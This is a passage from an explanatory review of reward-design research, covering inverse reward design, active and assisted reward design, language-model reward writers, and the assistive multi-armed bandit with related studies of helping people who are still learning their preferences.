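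The third experiment varied the number of environments. Independent design had lower regret and better ease ratings at every number tested, but its time saving was significant only with five environments, not with three, seven or nine. The main grid study also used five, and its environments left out some of the terrain types. So the 51.4% time saving probably comes from conditions that suit the method, and the lower regret is the more dependable result. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, Ratner and colleagues write that independent design "compares favorably" with joint design. That wording fits the results better than the preprint's "outperforms".

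### What the robot does with its uncertainty

The robot has a distribution over rewards but plans with the mean. Suppose the samples give lava a weight of −10, 0 or +10 equally often, because no training environment contained any. The mean is 0, so the robot drives through the lava as if it were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out this problem in 2017, so they had their robot plan for the worst case. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that planning with the mean ignores uncertainty and mention risk-averse planning as an alternative. The version they tested makes rewards easier to write but lacks the protection against surprises that inverse reward design was meant to provide.

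Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the designer's proxies are independent given the true reward. If she starts each room with the slider settings from the last one, a mistake can carry over, and the robot will count it as new evidence each time.

Conflicting proxies cause a different problem. In the two-path example with the even split, suppose the designer mistakenly writes a proxy that leads to the wrong path in the second environment. The combined likelihood of A is now 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.11, against 0.25 for B, so the probability of A drops to 30%. If the robot had assumed a much more reliable designer, with β = 10, that probability would drop to 0.02%, and a single mistake would leave the robot almost certain that she doesn't care which path it takes.

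Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study this kind of conflict between two rewards in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One inference method strongly favors toast and another strongly favors cake, so at least one of them relies on a wrong assumption. If the robot multiplies the likelihoods, the highest-scoring reward is likely to be useless, because every candidate fits one of the sources badly. Krasheninnikov et al. argue that the robot should become less certain instead.

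Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for rewards that fit behaviours between those the two input rewards produce. They tested it only in a toy environment, and it can't avoid a trade-off. The more the robot relies on what the two rewards agree on, the worse it does if both are wrong.

### Which environments should the designer see?

Participants in Ratner and colleagues' study worked with a handful of environments that someone else had picked. A company building self-driving cars may have millions of miles of recorded traffic, and the researchers left open how to choose a useful subset of it.

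One approach is to keep the environment and ask the designer better questions about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues including Hadfield-Menell, uses the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a night flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, but she never notices that she forgot to penalise night flights. Inverse reward design can't fill the gap, because all it learns is that the $7 flight was best. So the system asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would book a $6 night flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the one she wants, but her choice reveals how she feels about flying at night. In simulations with no human participants, small questions like this one did better than ordinary inverse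 reward design after as few as five answers.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot choose the environments instead. They build directly on both earlier methods: they use the probability model from inverse reward design, and they cite Ratner and colleagues for the option of writing a reward for the new environment alone. Each round goes like this:

1. The designer writes a reward for the current environment, or one for all the environments so far.
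2. The robot updates its posterior over the true reward.
3. It draws a set of candidate environments and estimates how much the designer's next reward would reduce its uncertainty in each.
4. It shows her the most informative one, and she revises the reward.

They tested this way of picking environments on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane. With simulated designers, it led to significantly lower regret than picking environments at random or picking the ones with the most obstacles and traffic close to the car. It worked whether the designer wrote separate rewards or a joint one. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the road was nearly empty, with two other cars, but the current reward still made the car crash.

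He and Dragan also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who had no example path to copy and designed rewards for the driving they preferred. This avoided the main weakness of the earlier user studies but left no true reward to compare with. The researchers instead counted violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, and their method led to the fewest. It also found near misses that broke none of the rules, which a search for violations would have overlooked.

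The method needs a simulator and a realistic supply of environments. If the real world contains something very different from anything in that supply, the designer won't see it in advance. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan a path for every sampled reward in every candidate environment.

### Reward design with language models

Some researchers now use language models to write rewards. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) automate the tuning loop in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. A model that processes images and text splits an instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a robot in simulation with each function, and the model then analyzes videos of the results to identify what went wrong and revises the code.

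In one run, a humanoid robot was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso. The model changed the reward so that moving the package forward counted only while both hands were touching it. On four whole-body tasks, another language model scored how well the robots' behaviour matched the instructions. The new system averaged 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.25 for rewards written by people and 0.47 for Eureka, an earlier system that revises its code using only numbers such as success rates. Because a language model gave these scores, they are weaker evidence than the success rates. The new system succeeded 42% of the time, Eureka slightly more often, and the rewards written by people 8% of the time.

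Fixing one subtask can still break another, a problem that previously arose between environments. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that prompting a language model for a complete reward function often fails, even with a very detailed description. Their system first uses a dialogue between two language models to choose a small set of features, such as the share of the population that is critically ill in a pandemic. It then generates pairs of outcomes, collects a preference for each pair and learns the features' weights from those preferences. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare, just as a reward is easier to get right for one environment than for several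 at once.

They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of behaviours matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On an insulin-dosing task that put the patient's health first, direct prompting for the reward scored 0.21, even though the description came from the true reward's code. Their system scored 0.84 with the same description and a language model judging the pairs. It did worse than direct prompting in one of the traffic tests. No human judged the pairs in any test.

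Neither of these papers cites Ratner and colleagues or inverse reward design, so they are separate attempts at the same problem. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), on teams of cooperating agents, does cite inverse reward design. The 2017 warning also applies to rewards written by language models. If Lee and colleagues' system revises a reward until the robot behaves well in a simulator, that reward is evidence about what people want in that simulator, and it may be wrong about anything the simulator leaves out.

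## The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit: helping people who are still learning what they like

People often don't know what they want until they have tried it, unlike the participants in Ratner and colleagues' studies, who could see the right path on the screen, or the cook in ChefWorld, who knew that she wanted soup. Nobody can tell whether they like durian before tasting it, and one bad durian isn't enough to decide. Chan and colleagues ask how a robot can help such a person when it sees only her choices and she is still changing her mind.

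Chan recalls that Hadfield-Menell proposed the project in the summer of 2017, when Chan was an intern at Berkeley. It began as a much broader framework, a version of the CIRL game in which the human has to discover her own reward function. A machine learning conference rejected that version in 2018. The reviewers asked what the practical lessons were, and why most of the experiments used one simple kind of problem. The authors then narrowed the paper to that kind of problem and added theorems. The published version doesn't mention CIRL, although the project grew directly out of it.

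### The bandit and the helper

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Each arm has its own fixed distribution of rewards. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward, so she has to divide her rounds between trying arms she knows little about and pulling the one that looks best. A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round falls to zero over time. Even a good strategy has to keep checking the other arms occasionally, so its total regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

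In the assistive version, each round goes like this:

1. The human requests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards they gave.
2. The robot sees the request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave. The robot doesn't see the reward.

The person and the robot both want the total reward to be as high as possible. Chan and colleagues describe a robot that helps someone organise a desk while she experiments with different layouts. It might show her a layout that improves her posture and that she would never have tried herself. The robot can always match what she would achieve alone by doing what she asks, so the question is when it can do better.

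### When copying works and when it fails

Helping is easy if the person is noisily optimal. Suppose her requests follow a fixed pattern in which she asks for the best arm more often than any other. The robot can count her requests and pull the most requested arm. Its expected total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts:

$$\sum_{i \neq j^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

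Here $f_i$ is the share of requests that go to arm $i$, $\mu_i$ is that arm's average reward, and $j^*$ is the best arm. With two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.2, the limit is 0.5 if she asks for the better one 90% of the time, and about 10 if she asks for it 60% of the time.

The same robot can fail for ever with someone who is still learning. Suppose her usual drink is always worth 0.5 to her, while a new one is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. She tries the new drink first and gets nothing from it. She is a greedy learner, meaning that she always requests the drink with the best average so far, so she goes back to her usual one. If the robot breaks the tie in the second round in favour of her latest request, it serves the usual drink from then on. Her average for the new drink stays at zero, so she keeps requesting the usual one, and each request gives the robot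 more evidence for the wrong drink. The pair lose 0.2 per round on average, and three games in ten start this way.

Chan and colleagues prove that, in problems of this kind, this can happen whenever a greedy learner is paired with a robot that copies her most frequent request. The learner's early mistake persists because it affects what she tries next, whereas random slips average out over time.

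Their remedy is for the robot to explore on her behalf. It sometimes pulls an arm regardless of her request, less and less often but without ever stopping. It could do this in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the arms in turn. Forced pulls would then make up 1% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1% of the first million. These forced tastes gradually bring her average for the new drink up towards 0.7, and she starts asking for it. In all other rounds the robot pulls the arm she has requested most often. This makes the pair consistent for any "noisily greedy" person, who requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, though. If she had requested the usual drink for a long time, the robot wouldn't switch until her requests for the new one outnumbered all those for the usual one.

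### A poor strategy that is easy to help

"Win-stay, lose-shift" is a simple rule for arms that return a reward of either 1 or 0. The player stays with an arm if it has just returned 1 and otherwise switches to another at random. On its own, the rule is a poor strategy because the player never settles on one arm. If two arms return 1 with probabilities of 70% and 50%, she spends three eighths of her rounds on the worse one, however long she plays.

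But a robot that knows she follows this rule can infer every reward from her next request. If it has just pulled arm 2 and she asks for arm 2 again, the arm gave a reward, and if she asks for any other arm, it didn't. The robot then has the same information as someone playing the bandit directly, so it can choose arms using the best known strategy instead of following her requests. Chan and colleagues prove that this team can match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit.

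She is in effect pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which teaches the robot even if she doesn't intend it to. A person who requested one arm after every win and another after every loss would be just as easy to help. Signalling doesn't lose her any reward here because the robot can overrule any request. This resembles the loophole in CIRL, where a human could simply transmit her goal. Chan and colleagues also tested two versions in which the arm she chooses always gets pulled, and win-stay, lose-shift was less attractive there.

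"The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" also proves a limit on how well any human-robot team can do. For the robot to find the best arm reliably, the person's requests must carry nearly as much information as it takes to identify that arm, less one bit. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely arms takes 10 bits, so a robot that is right 95% of the time needs at least 8.5 bits from her requests. With only two arms, the limit doesn't require her requests to carry any information. Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee that the robot will find the best arm, because she can't reveal anything about an arm that she has hardly tried.

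### Simulated learners

The best way to help is hard to calculate, because the robot must track what the person might believe about every arm. Chan and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on simulated games to train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next. Training used the rewards, but the network received only the requests and its own pulls as input. Each game had four arms and 50 rounds, and each arm gave a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability.

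With help, win-stay, lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The other results depended heavily on what the robot assumed about the person. The table gives the change in her total reward compared with playing alone:

| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she is ε-greedy | Robot assumes she is noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
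| ε-greedy (best arm so far, with occasional random pulls) | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks an arm as often as she thinks it is the best) | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might turn out well, with some noise) | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

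The worst case is an ε-greedy learner whose robot assumes she already knows what she likes. The exception is the upper credible limit rule in the last column, where the same wrong assumption still left the learner better off, though by only about half as much as the right one. This exception is important because other researchers had proposed the rule as a model of how people play bandits, so it has the best claim of these rules to resemble human behavior.

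Assuming the wrong kind of learner can also backfire. The ε-greedy person lost about 2.2 when her robot assumed she used Thompson sampling or the upper credible limit rule. But a robot that assumed an ε-greedy learner helped all four of the imperfect learners. That assumption might be a sensible default, though Chan and colleagues don't explain why it transfers so well.

Another test shows that the harm comes from assuming that the person already knows the best arm. The robot watched five requests and inferred how often each arm gave a reward. Under that assumption, its estimates were less accurate after watching than before for three of the five learning rules.

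The simulations were also consistent with the information limit. The more the first five requests revealed about the best arm, the lower the team's regret, with a correlation of −0.82. Most of the strategies in that comparison were variants of two rules, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. More deterministic learners were generally easier to help, because their requests depended more on their experience and less on chance.

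In one variant, the robot decided each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. The trained robot first tried out arms for her, then watched what she chose, and finally pulled the arm it judged best. A robot trained to help someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage.

### Real learners

No human subjects took part in any of this work. The closest human test is a related study, *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan. In it, 52 online participants played six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time. The roles were different, though, because the AI saw the rewards and could only suggest a machine, and the person made the choice.

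People playing alone had an average regret of 23, the same as a standard algorithm called UCB. A version of UCB that explores less towards the end had 22. When the two algorithms advised people, the gap between them grew to six points. A mostly greedy algorithm had a regret of 36 on its own but was about as good a partner as UCB. This supports the claim that the better player doesn't always make the better teammate, although here the algorithm's skill varied rather than the person's.

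People immediately switched to the suggested machine in only about one pull out of 30, but the suggestions influenced what they chose later. Some 21 people tried nearly everything and then settled, while 31 kept exploring at a steady rate. Pandya and colleagues sorted them into these groups by hand, so the boundary may be less clear than it sounds. Still, a robot with one fixed model of learning would probably misread many of them.

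One way round this is to learn the model from data. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 people getting used to a robot arm that drifted to one side, and trained a neural network to predict how their understanding changed. The robot then used this model to teach ten other people, exaggerating the drift at first so that they would notice it. They steered the arm significantly better with this help than without it. But there is a correct description of how an arm moves, and the robot had it from the start. Tian and colleagues studied changing goals and preferences only in simulation, where they also gave the robot the right ones in advance. A robot helping someone find out what she likes has no such answer to guide her towards.

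Even an accurate model of a person's biases can do harm. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated an overly risk-averse person and a robot that was given the exact form of her bias and corrected for it. The robot could also observe which type of reward came up, but not its value to her. When the risky arm was better, the correction raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, narrowly missing statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safe arm was better, her caution had been helping her, and the correction significantly lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2.

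### What became of the idea

Chan later judged that the paper's main contribution was pointing out the need to model learning, and that its setting may have been too simple to be interesting. Chan also thought the paper would have been much stronger with an application to real human data in place of several of the theorems. The paper also gives no method for building a model of learning into a practical algorithm, because the neural network finds its strategy by brute force.

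Chan also thinks that almost nobody in AI safety built on the paper. By 2022, the standard method was to train a reward model on people's preferences between outputs, then train a language model to score well on it. That method doesn't include a human acting alongside the AI or represent people's uncertainty about what they want. Assistance games seemed too hard to apply to large models.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their Minecraft house-building game. They first trained a recurrent network with the same reinforcement learning algorithm that Chan and colleagues used. The assistant didn't help, because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. In their own system, AssistanceZero, a network predicts the goal and the person's next action, and a separate search through possible moves uses those predictions to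 decide what to do. In simulation, this assistant built about a quarter of each house.

Real players rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Solving a large assistance game is therefore within reach, but these players knew from the start which house they wanted. The proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues for training chatbots has the same limitation. One language model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would benefit from asking questions, but the simulated user would never discover partway through that she wanted something else.

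In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. As in 2016, the problem is hard because the two players could follow a huge number of rules. Over many rounds, the algorithms earn at least about 63% of what the best pair of rules would earn. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Unlike in the assistive bandit, the human knows her preference in every round and the assistant sees the reward. The human also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do.

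### What a learner's choices reveal

Two other papers from 2026 study people who are still learning, but with an observer who only watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call the assistive bandit the closest related work. They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret falls to zero. An observer who always predicts that the learner's last choice is the best one does almost as well as she does.

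This is consistent with the drinks example, where copying fails because a greedy learner can stop exploring too soon and so isn't a no-regret learner. Copying is safe with people who explore enough by themselves, but in the experiments that Pandya and colleagues review, people explored too much, too little, or both.

However, a no-regret learner may reveal nothing beyond her favourite. If she always orders coffee, a robot that finds it sold out can't tell whether to bring tea, which she may like almost as much or hate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can overcome this in general. But her mistakes are useful to the robot if her choices settle into a known pattern, such as a Boltzmann distribution. If she ends up ordering coffee 73% of the time and tea 27%, and the robot knows that β = 1, it can work out that coffee is worth one unit more to her than tea.

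Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to infer the learner's current beliefs, which may be wrong. In the drinks example, the method would reveal that she thinks the new drink is worthless. A robot that also remembered serving it only once would have good reason to serve it again. The method works only while she is still exploring, because once she almost always picks one arm, very different beliefs lead to the same behaviour. It also needs good estimates of how likely she is to choose each arm. To get these in one experiment, Petriconi and colleagues had a simulated learner keep its choice probabilities fixed for at least 500 rounds at a time, ten times the length of a whole game in the 2019 simulations.

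The observer cannot intervene in either paper. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open how much more the observer could learn by acting through the person, as the robot in the assistive bandit does.
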